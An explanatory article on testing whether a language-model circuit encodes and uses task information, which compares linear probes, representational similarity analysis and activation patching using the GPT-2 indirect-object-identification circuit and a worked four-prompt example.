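# Combining Probes, Similarity Measures and Activation Patching to Test Whether a Language Model Circuit Encodes and Uses Task Information

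## What it means for a circuit to encode and use information

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, contrast it with behavioural testing, which looks only at inputs and outputs. Researchers in this field who study language models often conclude that a small group of a model's components carries some piece of information, and that the model needs that information for a task. Some of the evidence comes from recording the numbers inside the model while it runs, and some from changing those numbers and seeing how the answer changes. The results can conflict. Even when they agree, the agreement can be weaker evidence than it seems, because two measurements may share a flaw.

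### Transformers and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which work in parallel, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small nonlinear network that processes each token position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. A component's activations are the numbers it computes on a given prompt.

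Heads and MLPs do not overwrite the vector at a position. They add to it. After layer ℓ the vector is

h_ℓ = h_0 + a_1 + m_1 + … + a_ℓ + m_ℓ

where h_0 is the token's starting vector and a_k and m_k are the outputs of the attention heads and the MLP in layer k at that position. This running sum is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and all layers exchange information through it. They also point out that a head's basic action is to move information, reading from the residual stream at one token and writing to it at another. MLPs cannot do this, since they never see more than one position. And whatever a layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer actively removes it, so information can outlive its purpose.

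A site is a place in the model where a researcher measures or alters something, specified by layer, token position and component.

### A circuit for finding the right name

A circuit is a part of a model that carries out some task, where the model is drawn as a graph with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. The best-known example in a language model is from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, performs a task called indirect object identification (IOI). A typical prompt reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct next word is "Mary". John, the subject, appears twice, and Mary, the indirect object, appears once. Across 100,000 such prompts, the model gave the indirect object a higher logit than the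 subject 99.3% of the time, with a mean gap (the logit difference) of 3.56. According to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), researchers still use the task because the right answer is a single token, which makes scoring easy, and because the prompts vary along controlled dimensions such as names, places and sentence template.

The circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, which together find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Duplicate Token Heads act at the second "John", attend back to the first one, and write a signal that the name has occurred before. Induction Heads produce the same signal less directly, using Previous Token Heads, which copy information about each token to the next one. S-Inhibition Heads act at the end of the prompt, where they read the signal from the second "John" and steer the Name Mover Heads away from that name. The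 Name Mover Heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Negative Name Mover Heads work against the Name Mover Heads and lower the model's confidence, perhaps as a hedge against large errors. Backup Name Mover Heads do little unless the Name Mover Heads are disabled, in which case they take over their role.

To test the account, Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside the circuit, removing its contribution by replacing its output with its average over prompts containing three unrelated names. The circuit alone kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. To their surprise, knocking out all the Name Mover Heads at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads compensated. A small effect from an ablation is therefore poor evidence that a component does nothing in normal operation.

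### Creating, organising and relying on information

In the claim that this circuit "represents which name is repeated", the repeated name is the task variable, the quantity on which the answer depends. The claim could mean that the circuit creates this information, that the circuit organises its activations according to the repeated name, or that the model relies on this information when it answers. Each meaning predicts something different, so a circuit can satisfy one and fail another.

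If the circuit creates the information, a simple readout should fail to recover the repeated name from the activations before the circuit acts and succeed afterwards. A high score at one site cannot establish this, because the name may have been just as easy to read several layers earlier.

Activations are organised by the repeated name when prompts that repeat the same name produce activations that are close together, and prompts that repeat different names produce activations that are far apart, even if the prompts differ in other ways. This is a stricter requirement than a successful readout, which needs only a direction that separates the two groups, even if the separation is small compared with the other variation in the activations.

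A model relies on the information at a site if changing that information changes the model's answer in the expected way. If a researcher changes only the information at the site, from "John is repeated" to "Mary is repeated", the answer should switch from Mary to John. A general drop in performance would not be enough to show reliance, because many kinds of damage can make a model worse at a task without producing this particular wrong answer.

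A successful intervention can show that changing a component changes behaviour without showing what the component computes. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call the first causal relevance and the second causal role, and illustrate the difference with zebra finches. Silencing a certain song region disrupts singing at once, but after a permanent lesion to the region the bird recovers. The sudden silencing disrupted other regions downstream, so its effect overstated the silenced region's own contribution.

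### Encoding is not use

Neuroscientists and philosophers have studied the difference between carrying information and using it for longer than language model researchers have. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) separates four properties of an internal state: it may carry information, the information may be useful for the system's goals, it may be in a format that the rest of the system could read, and the system may actually use it. In the paper's example, the brain of a rat looking for food in a maze might hold the texture of the walls in a readable form, even though the texture wouldn't help the rat find its way. A state can also contain useful, readable information that nothing downstream uses.

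*Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) formally states two of these gaps. The first is that information can be present without being decodable, meaning recoverable by a readout. If a site stores only the square of a signed number, its activation still depends statistically on that number, but no readout, linear or otherwise, can recover the sign. The second is that a variable M can be decodable but unused. If a system's output depends on another variable Z instead, a readout may recover M perfectly even though setting M to any value does not change the output.

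Transformers are likely to encode information they no longer use, because the residual stream accumulates what earlier layers wrote and a variable can remain readable long after the last component that used it. *Representational Evidence*, part of the online guide Mechanistic Validity on standards of evidence for circuits, makes this point. In vision transformers that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that a probe could read the count accurately from final-layer tokens, although replacing those tokens no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, swapping object tokens flipped the model's answer even though probes recovered little about the count, so a poor probe result doesn't prove that a site is unused.

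Two descriptions of a network can agree about what it encodes but differ about what it uses, as a small experiment by Prince, Alvarez and Konkle shows in *Representation with a capital 'R'*. They fitted two regressions that predicted the response of a face-selective region in the human brain from the activations of one layer of an image-recognition network. The regressions differed only in the constraints on their weights, and they predicted new responses about equally well. For each regression, the researchers then disabled the 1% of units with the largest weights and recorded which of 1,000 image categories the network now failed to recognise. The two patterns of damage correlated at only 0.149. This case study covers one layer and one person's brain data, but it shows that equal fit does not imply that two sets of units have the same function in the network.

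Pohl, Walker and colleagues write in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* that "use implies causality". They consider a brain area that receives spillover from the region that actually does the processing. Its activity would correlate with the stimulus and with the animal's choice without contributing to the choice. Passive recording cannot rule this out with certainty, so they give special weight to experiments that alter the neural response directly while leaving the stimulus unchanged.

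### What "creates" can mean in a deterministic network

Taken literally, the claim that a circuit creates information about its input is false for every circuit in every standard transformer. When a model processes a prompt, its activations are a fixed function of that prompt. Write X for the prompt, V for the task variable and f(X) for the activations. The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, then says

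I(V; f(X)) ≤ I(V; X)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Processing can preserve information or lose it, and never adds any. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) draws what it calls a "stunning" consequence: under a mild assumption, the internal vectors of BERT, a widely studied language model, contain exactly as much information about any linguistic property as the original sentence does.

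So mutual information is a poor guide to what a network accomplishes. *Conditional probing* (2021) illustrates this with an encoding that assigns every sentence its own integer. The integers have the same mutual information with any property as BERT's vectors, but they are very hard to use. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) instead measures the information available to an agent who must learn how the encoding relates to the property from limited data. On that measure, processing can increase information, which is closer to what people mean when they say that a layer "computes" something.

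For a circuit, "creates" can then mean one of two things. One is that the circuit makes a variable linearly accessible when it was not before. An example is whether the third name in an IOI prompt matches the first. If each name is coded as 1 for Mary and −1 for John, a site holding both has the activation (x, y). The names match at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and differ at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and no straight line separates the matching pairs from the others. If a component computes the product xy and writes it as a third coordinate, a single threshold is enough, because the product is 1 for a match and −1 otherwise. The component makes the answer linearly accessible even though x and y already determined it. Baker and colleagues describe a biological counterpart, in which signals leaving the retina already contain an object's identity, but the brain must process them further before a linear readout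 can recover it.

The other meaning is transport, or moving information from one token position to another. At the last token of the IOI prompt, "to", the residual stream initially encodes only that token and its position. In prompts of equal length, this initial state is the same whether the answer is Mary or John, so it contains zero bits of information about the names. Attention heads then bring in information from earlier positions. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits the information in the activations to what the whole prompt contains but allows any single position to gain information. The IOI circuit both detects the duplicate at the second "John" and carries the result to the end of the sentence.

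### Four measurements and the idea of convergent evidence

Researchers mostly test such claims with four measurements. A linear probe tests whether a linear classifier or regression trained on frozen activations can predict the task variable. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) computes the distance between the activations for every pair of prompts and correlates these distances with another set, often one built from a hypothesis about the task. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) scores from 0 to 1 how similarly two sets of activations, such as those of two layers, arrange the same prompts. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of the model with the activation from a run on another prompt, the donor prompt, and measures the change in output.

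Combining probes, similarity measures and activation patching follows an old idea in psychology. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) argued that a score on a personality or ability test always reflects both the trait and the method, so a single method can never show how much of the score comes from the trait. They argued that confidence should come from agreement between independent methods. They placed such agreement on a continuum from reliability, when the procedures are very similar, to validity, when they are very different. Convergent evidence is agreement of the second kind, between methods whose errors have different causes.

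Campbell and Fiske also required that measures of different things differ, which they called discriminant validation. In one of their examples, a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, while classmates' ratings of courtesy and a word-association test of courtesy correlated at 0.13. The whole table suggests that the ratings mostly captured something about how children rate each other, though someone who saw only the first figure might have concluded that courteous children are honest. Campbell and Fiske therefore asked that measurements of one trait by two methods agree more closely than measurements of two traits by one method. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, defend this logic but note that the original version had no significance tests and relied on raw correlations, which mix real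 relations with measurement error.

Mechanistic Validity applies the scheme to circuits. If activation patching and an analysis of the model's weights pick out the same heads for IOI, that supports the circuit. But if both methods also pick out those heads for every other task, the agreement reflects the methods more than the circuit. By this standard, the evidence for the IOI circuit is good but uneven. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* objects that Wang and colleagues used the same family of interventions to find and test the circuit, and that other researchers have since found different circuits that reproduce the behaviour comparably well. It adds that nobody has systematically checked whether removing the 26 heads leaves performance on unrelated tasks intact. As some independent support, Wang and colleagues also used the weights of the Name Mover Heads to calculate what these heads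 would write if they attended fully to a name. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head.

The independence of methods is a matter of degree, as Campbell and Fiske said. Probes, RSA and CKA all use recorded activations, so badly chosen prompts can raise all three scores. Patching intervenes in the computation and therefore has different problems, such as backup heads that mask an effect, but it also depends on the choice of prompts.

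### Four prompts

A small example shows how a site can satisfy one claim and fail another. Suppose we vary the place and the repeated name in the IOI prompt. The place is a nuisance variable, meaning that it changes from prompt to prompt but should not affect the answer. Suppose also that a site has only two dimensions and that its activations are as follows.

| Prompt | Place (nuisance variable) | Repeated name (task variable) | Correct answer | Activation |
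|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | store | John | Mary | (10, 1) |
| 2 | store | Mary | John | (10, −1) |
| 3 | park | John | Mary | (−10, 1) |
| 4 | park | Mary | John | (−10, −1) |

The site encodes the repeated name perfectly in the sign of the second coordinate, which is the task variable. But it organises its activations almost entirely by place. The activations for prompts 1 and 2, which need different answers, are 2 units apart, while those for prompts 1 and 3, which need the same answer, are 20 units apart.

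Measures from Pohl and colleagues describe part of this. With the four prompts equally likely, the activation has 2 bits of variability, and the repeated name accounts for 1 of them. Sensitivity, the share of the task variable's variability that the activation captures, is 1/1 = 1. Specificity, the share of the activation's variability that the task variable explains, is 1/2. Invariance to the place is 0, because once the repeated name is fixed, all the remaining variation comes from the place. If the first coordinate were 0.1 instead of 10, the distances would change greatly, but these three values would stay the same.

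The table doesn't show whether the model relies on the second coordinate. A later component might use the coordinate's sign to choose the name, in which case flipping the sign would flip the answer. Or the model might get the repeated name from another site and never use this coordinate. The four activations would be the same in both cases.

The prompts form a crossed design, in which every place occurs with every repeated name. With only prompts 1 and 4, the first coordinate would predict the repeated name as well as the second does. The two activations would lie about 20 units apart, which would look like strong organisation by the task variable even though nearly all of the distance is due to the place. Patching the activation from prompt 4 into a run on prompt 1 would change the place and the name together, so any effect on the answer could come from either. No analysis of these two prompts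 alone could separate the effects, because the place determines the name. Pohl and colleagues describe the same problem with apples. If all the ripe apples in an experiment are red, a brain response to colour will look like a response to ripeness, and the remedy is to include a variety that can be green when ripe.

Prompts that cross two variables can still confound one of them with a third. All four prompts above begin "When Mary and John", so John is always the second name mentioned, and changing which name is repeated also changes its position. Wang and colleagues found that the S-Inhibition Heads in the real circuit pass on both the repeated name and the position where it first occurred, and that the position has the greater effect. When they patched the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads with activations from sentences that altered the position signal, the logit difference fell by at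 least 88% of the drop they got from patching the S-Inhibition Heads. Patching from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position produced less than 8% of that drop. Separating the effects of name and position would require four more prompts that begin "When John and Mary".

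## Linear probes: testing whether the information can be read out

A linear probe tests whether a task variable can be decoded from a model's activations at a given site. The probe is trained while the model's weights stay fixed. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, applied the method to image classifiers and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. Much of the later research on probes is about how much of a probe's score comes from the activations and how much comes from the probe itself, the choice of prompts or the input text.

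### Fitting a probe

The researcher first chooses where to probe. In the IOI task, the obvious positions are the second "John", where the circuit detects the repetition, and the final "to", where the model produces its answer. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026), a study of small transformers that add numbers, placed its probes at the "=" sign, because by then the model must have computed everything it needs for the first output token. It fitted probes after each of the four layers, using 5,000 addition problems that did not overlap with the evaluation set.

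Next the researcher collects activations, formatting the prompts exactly as the model normally receives them, because small formatting errors can change the results. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes a pipeline that inserted the start-of-text marker twice for one model. The probe performed at chance, and removing the duplicate changed both the score and the choice of layer.

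Splitting the prompts at random into training and test sets is often wrong. The same study had pairs of nearly identical prompts with opposite labels. A random split put one member of a pair in the training set and the other in the test set, and accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244, far below chance, because the probe gave each test prompt the label of its near-copy. Keeping pairs together raised accuracy to 0.56. If the near-copies had shared a label, the random split would have inflated accuracy instead, which is harder to notice. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) avoids both problems by keeping pairs together and never letting a template context appear in both sets. Holding out vocabulary that isn't part of the label, such as the places and objects in IOI prompts, also helps. Probes can also depend on the source of the texts. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across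 Learner Corpora* (2026), which probed for the writer's language proficiency, found a 37.9% drop in performance on texts from other collections.

For a variable with K possible values, the probe minimises

L(W, b) = −(1/n) Σ_i log softmax(W h_i + b)[y_i] + λ‖W‖²

where h_i is the activation on prompt i, y_i is the correct value, and softmax turns K scores into probabilities. The first term is small when the probe gives the correct values high probability, and the second penalises large weights. The loss is convex, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. For a numerical variable, such as a count or a latitude, ridge regression minimises

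L(w, b) = Σ_i (y_i − w·h_i − b)² + λ‖w‖²

If the activations and labels have mean zero, the solution is w = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹Hᵀy, where H has one activation per row and λ is the penalty. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) rescaled each dimension using the training set's mean and standard deviation, tried penalties from 1/4 to 32, and kept the one with the smallest error on a separate development set. The penalty also affects whether the probe finds a direction that the model uses.

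Finally, the researcher evaluates the probe on the test set and repeats the process for other layers and positions. Common metrics are accuracy, R² (the share of a numerical variable's variance that the probe predicts) and AUROC (the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one). The researcher should choose the best layer using the development set, because the highest of many test results is partly due to luck.

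### A probe on the four prompts

In the four-prompt example, the label is 1 when the repeated name is John and −1 when it is Mary. The probe w = (0, 1) with b = 0 outputs the second coordinate, whose sign is right for all four prompts. Ridge regression finds the same direction. HᵀH is diagonal with entries 400 and 4, and Hᵀy = (0, 4), so w = (0, 4/(4 + λ)). A larger penalty λ shrinks the output without changing its sign. The probe gives zero weight to the place, even though the place accounts for 99% of the variance in the activations.

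If we instead train the probe on only prompts 1 and 4, the two activations differ along (10, 1), so ridge regression puts ten times as much weight on the place coordinate as on the name coordinate. The probe is right on both training prompts and wrong on the other two, because it has in effect learned to detect the place.

### Controls for the probe's own learning

A flexible probe can learn to solve the task itself instead of reading out an answer that is already there. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this for ELMo, an early language model built from recurrent networks. Their probes assigned each word a part of speech from a set of 45. In the control task, each distinct word instead got a random label that it kept wherever it appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorising which word had which label. They defined

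selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The hidden layer improved accuracy on the real task by just 0.1 points but gave the probe a much greater capacity to memorise.

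Many recent studies shuffle the labels prompt by prompt instead. *Inside the Loop* (2026), which studies transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly, calls an intermediate result decodable when accuracy with real labels exceeds accuracy with shuffled labels by at least 0.5. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained probes with random labels on DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, and found that they predicted the model's final answer no better than chance. Labels drawn separately for each prompt contain no pattern that carries over to new prompts, so even a probe that could solve the whole task would score at chance. The result therefore doesn't support the paper's conclusion that its probes read out information without doing extra computation of their own. Shuffling is still useful for measuring chance accuracy, including any advantage from unequal classes or from picking the best of many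 layers.

Control tasks have problems too. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* notes that a lookup table with no learned parameters solves the control task for every word in the training set. Control accuracy therefore depends largely on how easily a probe can identify the word, which varies between sites. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), control accuracy fell substantially when the researchers replaced the trained model with a random one, although the control labels were equally arbitrary for both.

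Fixed selectivity thresholds are hard to defend. Mechanistic Validity's *E02 — Linear Probe* treats a selectivity above 0.3 as a sign of genuine structure. ELMo's second layer passes with 0.314 and its first layer fails with 0.26, even though the linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer. Selectivity against shuffled labels also can't exceed 0.5 for a variable with two equally common values.

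### Controls for what the input already provides

Information in the input text can survive a pass through almost any network, trained or not. Alain and Bengio saw this in an untrained image classifier, whose random layers cut a probe's error on handwritten digits from 8% to 2%. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison with an untrained network into a significance test. (The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead fish.) The researcher creates B copies of the network with new random weights, fits the same kind of probe to each, and calculates

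p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1)

The researchers used 100 random copies in each of three experiments. On BERT, probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer, but at no layer did they do significantly better than probes on the random copies. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better only in the middle layers. The third experiment predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model. The researchers kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer, and randomised only the layers above. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the random layers. The final layers of the trained model did clearly better than the random ones.

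Randomising all the weights tests whether training matters, while randomising all but the embeddings tests whether the later layers add anything to them. If the probe does as well on the random copies as on the trained network, it gives no evidence that training put the information there, though the trained network may still contain it.

Another control trains a classifier on the text instead of the network's activations. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used probes to predict which capabilities a user's request calls for. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probe was right 94.0% of the time, compared with 83.3% for a classifier trained only on word counts and 86.0% for one trained on short word sequences. The gap was wider on 220 requests with misleading wording, where the probe scored 60.5% and the text classifiers scored between 36% and 39%. The wording alone was therefore enough to reach most of the probe's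 original score, but not all of it.

In the IOI task, a baseline that counts words can identify the repeated name perfectly, since it is the only name that appears twice, so no probe can beat it. A fairer baseline for a circuit uses only the token at the probed position. At the final "to", this baseline performs at chance, so a successful probe there shows that the model has moved the information to that position. *Which State Should Prediction Read?* (2026) uses a similar baseline, which predicts the next token from the current one alone. The paper studies models that keep a running state of the text separate from their predictions. In one of them, a probe on the state predicted the next token with a loss of 5.35, slightly worse than the baseline's 5.24, while a probe on an ordinary transformer reached 3.69.

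Researchers can fit a second probe at the same site to predict a nuisance variable. In the four-prompt example, a probe with w = (1, 0) recovers the place perfectly, so the perfect score for the repeated name doesn't show that the site specialises in the name. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) applies this control to a task in which the model has to infer an abstract rule, fitting one probe for the rule and another for the identity of the last visible token.

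### Scoring by description length

Accuracy ignores how hard the probe had to work. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed counting the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. In the simpler of their two methods, the sender transmits the labels in blocks and retrains the probe after each block to encode the next one more cheaply. The total is

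L = t_1 log₂ K − Σ_i log₂ p_i(next block of labels)

where t_1 is the size of the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and p_i is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the labels in the next. If the labels follow a simple rule in the activations, the probe learns it early and the later blocks cost little. A probe that has to memorise word by word produces a long code, even if it becomes accurate in the end.

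Voita and Titov tested this on Hewitt and Liang's control task. With a flexible probe on ELMo's embedding layer, accuracy was higher for the random labels (96.3%) than for real parts of speech (93.7%), but the random labels took 302 kilobits to send and the real ones 173. Code lengths were also more stable, since changing the probe's random seed changed the ranking of ELMo's upper layers by accuracy but not by code length. The method separates easy regularities from memorisation, but it doesn't show which variable produces the regularity. If the place predicted the repeated name, as in prompts 1 and 4, the code would be short too.

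### Reading accuracy across layers

Probe accuracy often jumps at a particular layer, and the jump can have several causes. Mechanistic Validity interprets such a jump as a sign that the layer "computes or consolidates" the variable. An attention head may instead have copied the variable from another position where it was already decodable. The researcher can check this by probing other positions at earlier layers. Probing between the attention heads and the MLP shows which of them caused the jump. The layer may also have only strengthened the signal or removed other variation, making the variable easier to find for a probe with limited data.

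A variable may also become decodable well before it affects the answer. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, the vision transformer makes its prediction from a special summary token. Probes recovered the count from this token with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but replacing the token changed the answer only when it was done in the final layers. The researchers suggest that attention was still writing new information into the token in the middle layers.

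The residual stream explains why information can also remain decodable after its last use. Suppose a probe with weights w works at layer ℓ. At a later layer L its output, leaving aside the constant b, is

w·h_L = w·h_ℓ + Σ_k w·(a_k + m_k), for k = ℓ+1, …, L

If later components write nothing along w, the sum is zero and the probe works exactly as well at layer L, whether or not any of those components read the variable.

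### What high and low scores imply

Probe accuracy is a lower bound on how accurately a linear readout can extract the information, although Mechanistic Validity's guide calls it "an upper bound on what the model could extract linearly". The best possible linear readout does at least as well on new prompts as the trained probe, apart from sampling error. The trained probe may do worse because it was trained on too few prompts or with too strong a regularization penalty, or because its loss measures something other than accuracy.

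The earlier example of matching names shows the last of these. The names match at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and differ at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). If all four activations are equally common, the classification loss is lowest when every weight is zero, so the probe gives each prompt a 50% probability of having matching names. But the linear rule "the names match if x + y is greater than 1" gets three of the four right. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a linear readout would fail. In the counting study, each probe had to fit 768 dimensions using one token from each of 750 training images, so the low accuracy in the middle layers might partly reflect a shortage of data.

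The guide also describes linear decodability as a necessary condition for use, which is too strong. In the name example, a later MLP could compute

ReLU(x + y) + ReLU(−x − y)

where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The result is 2 when the names match and 0 when they differ, so the model's answer could depend entirely on the match even though no linear readout fully recovers it at this site. Linear decodability is necessary only when whatever reads the site does so linearly.

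Quadratic probes can find some of what linear ones miss. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) look for families of probes that have a limited number of parameters and don't depend on the coordinates used to describe the activations. They prove that the only such families of single-output probes are the polynomials up to a fixed degree, with linear probes as degree 1. On a task that required checking agreement between tokens, quadratic probes beat linear ones by 16.8 to 20.0 AUROC points in Pythia models of several sizes. But more flexible probes are harder to interpret. In the addition study, probes with a hidden layer found slightly more signal than linear ones, but part of it disappeared at the next layer, and the researchers concluded that the probe itself was partly solving the problem.

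### Equally accurate probes can measure different things

Suppose T is a task variable and N a nuisance variable, each 0 or 1. A probe that outputs T and a probe that outputs T + N/2 both rank every example with T = 1 above every example with T = 0, so both have a perfect AUROC. But changing N alone moves the second probe's output half as much as changing T does. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) investigates how often this happens in practice.

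Klein fitted linear probes to Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B at seven depths, using the average activation over each text. Each of the four combinations of task and nuisance variable had 70 standard probes. The two variables agreed 90% of the time in the training data. Klein then compared the probes' outputs on test texts before and after edits meant to change only the nuisance variable. Crowd workers wrote the edits for the restaurant reviews, and a language model wrote the others. The table gives the average change in output as a fraction of the distance between the two classes, for probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best.

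| Texts | Task variable | Nuisance variable | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Biographies | Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Product reviews | Negative opinion | Negation | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Product reviews | Negative opinion | First-person wording | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

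For some of the most accurate probes, rewriting only the comments about food moved the service score most of the way to the opposite class. A probe's accuracy did not reliably predict whether it had this problem. The rank correlation between AUROC and sensitivity to the irrelevant attribute ranged from −0.61 to 0.38 across settings.

The main cause was the training data. In ordinary product reviews, first-person wording has almost no relation to opinion, yet probes relied on it more than on negation, which is related to opinion. When Klein trained probes on data in which the two variables were unrelated, the average shift fell to within 0.08 of zero for the biographies and product reviews. It remained as high as 0.28 for the restaurant reviews, where the activations represented opinions of food and service in similar directions. The restaurant figures are also the least certain, because only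 41% of those edits passed checks by both of the language models used to review them, and the size of the effect depended on which edits Klein counted.

Klein also tested a remedy that requires labels for the nuisance variable but no edited texts. Choosing the probe that did best on examples where the two variables disagreed reduced sensitivity in the settings where it was high, and lowered AUROC by at most 0.012 on average. In the four-prompt example, this means training on prompts 1 and 4 and testing on prompts 2 and 3. Klein's experiments tested what a probe's output responds to in the text, not what the models themselves use.

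### Syntax probes and grammatical performance

In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested whether models with more accurate grammar probes perform better on grammar, as one might expect if models rely on what the probes recover. They studied 32 open models of up to 8 billion parameters, training three kinds of probe to recover which words in a sentence depend on which. One of them, the structural probe, learns a matrix B such that ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² approximates the number of steps between words i and j in the sentence's grammatical tree. They measured performance on BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one.

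None of the probes significantly predicted overall performance. For the structural probe, the p-value was 0.117 and the adjusted R² was 0.049, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28. Thirty-two models are too few to distinguish a correlation of that size from zero, so a weak relationship may exist. Two of the probes predicted performance on one of the benchmark's 13 grammatical phenomena, the agreement of words like "himself" with the words they refer to. But a control probe, trained on similarities in word meaning, significantly predicted performance on irregular word forms, so an isolated correlation is poor evidence that syntax is responsible.

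Comparing results within each model avoids relying on a small sample of models. Agarwal and colleagues took four difficult sets of sentence pairs and checked whether the probe recovered the one grammatical link that should decide the answer, such as the link between a subject and its verb. In three of the four sets, the probe's success matched the model's only 40% to 60% of the time for most models. They also compared the probe's scores on sentences from pairs the model got right with its scores on sentences from pairs the model got wrong. Only 8 of the 67 sets had at least five models with significantly higher probe scores for the pairs they got right.

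## Representational similarity analysis: testing how the information is arranged

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) uses the distances between activations to test whether they are arranged by the task variable, which a successful probe can't show. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini introduced the method in neuroscience in 2008. Researchers couldn't compare brains and computer models part by part, because they didn't know which unit of a network matched which spot in a brain scan. RSA compares distances instead, since any system that responds to a set of stimuli yields one distance for each pair of stimuli.

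### From activations to a score

The researcher chooses prompts that vary the task variable and records the activation h_i for each prompt at one site. The representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM) is the table of distances between these activations:

D_ij = d(h_i, h_j)

The table is symmetric, so n prompts give n(n − 1)/2 distinct distances. The researcher then builds a target RDM from the hypothesis about the task. For a variable with separate categories, the simplest target has T_ij = 0 when prompts i and j share the same value and T_ij = 1 when they don't. For a number, the target can be the difference between the two values. (Researchers can also compare the RDMs of two layers, though they mostly use CKA for that.)

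The RSA score is the correlation between the two lists of distances. Most researchers use Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each distance with its rank, because the hypothesis predicts which pairs are farther apart but not by how much. A target made of zeros and ones has many tied ranks. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023) warn in *Statistical inference on representational geometries* that the ordinary Spearman coefficient is biased towards RDMs with ties. They prefer a variant that averages over random ways of breaking the ties. The choice of coefficient matters most when a researcher compares targets with different numbers of ties.

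The standard significance test for a correlation fails here because the distances aren't independent. A set of 1,050 prompts gives 550,725 distances, and each prompt contributes to 1,049 of them. The researcher instead shuffles the labels across prompts, rebuilds the target, recalculates the score, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffled scores at least as high as the original score.

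A nuisance variable can have its own target RDM. If r_DT is the correlation between the activation RDM and the task target, r_DN the correlation between the activation RDM and the nuisance target, and r_TN the correlation between the two targets, the partial correlation is

r_DT·N = (r_DT − r_DN r_TN) / √((1 − r_DN²)(1 − r_TN²))

It measures how well the task target predicts the distances once the nuisance target has accounted for what it can.

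### The four prompts as distances

The four prompts from the earlier example have activations (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1), and they form six pairs. In the table, 1 means the two prompts differ.

| Pair | Repeated name (task target) | Place (nuisance target) | Distance | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 1 | 20 | 3.5 |
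| 2 and 4 | 0 | 1 | 20 | 3.5 |
| 1 and 4 | 1 | 1 | 20.1 | 5.5 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 20.1 | 5.5 |

The two pairs with the same repeated name have an average rank of 3.5. The four pairs with different names have ranks of 1.5, 1.5, 5.5 and 5.5, which also average 3.5. The RSA score for the repeated name is therefore exactly 0, even though a linear probe decodes the name without error. The score for the place is 0.87.

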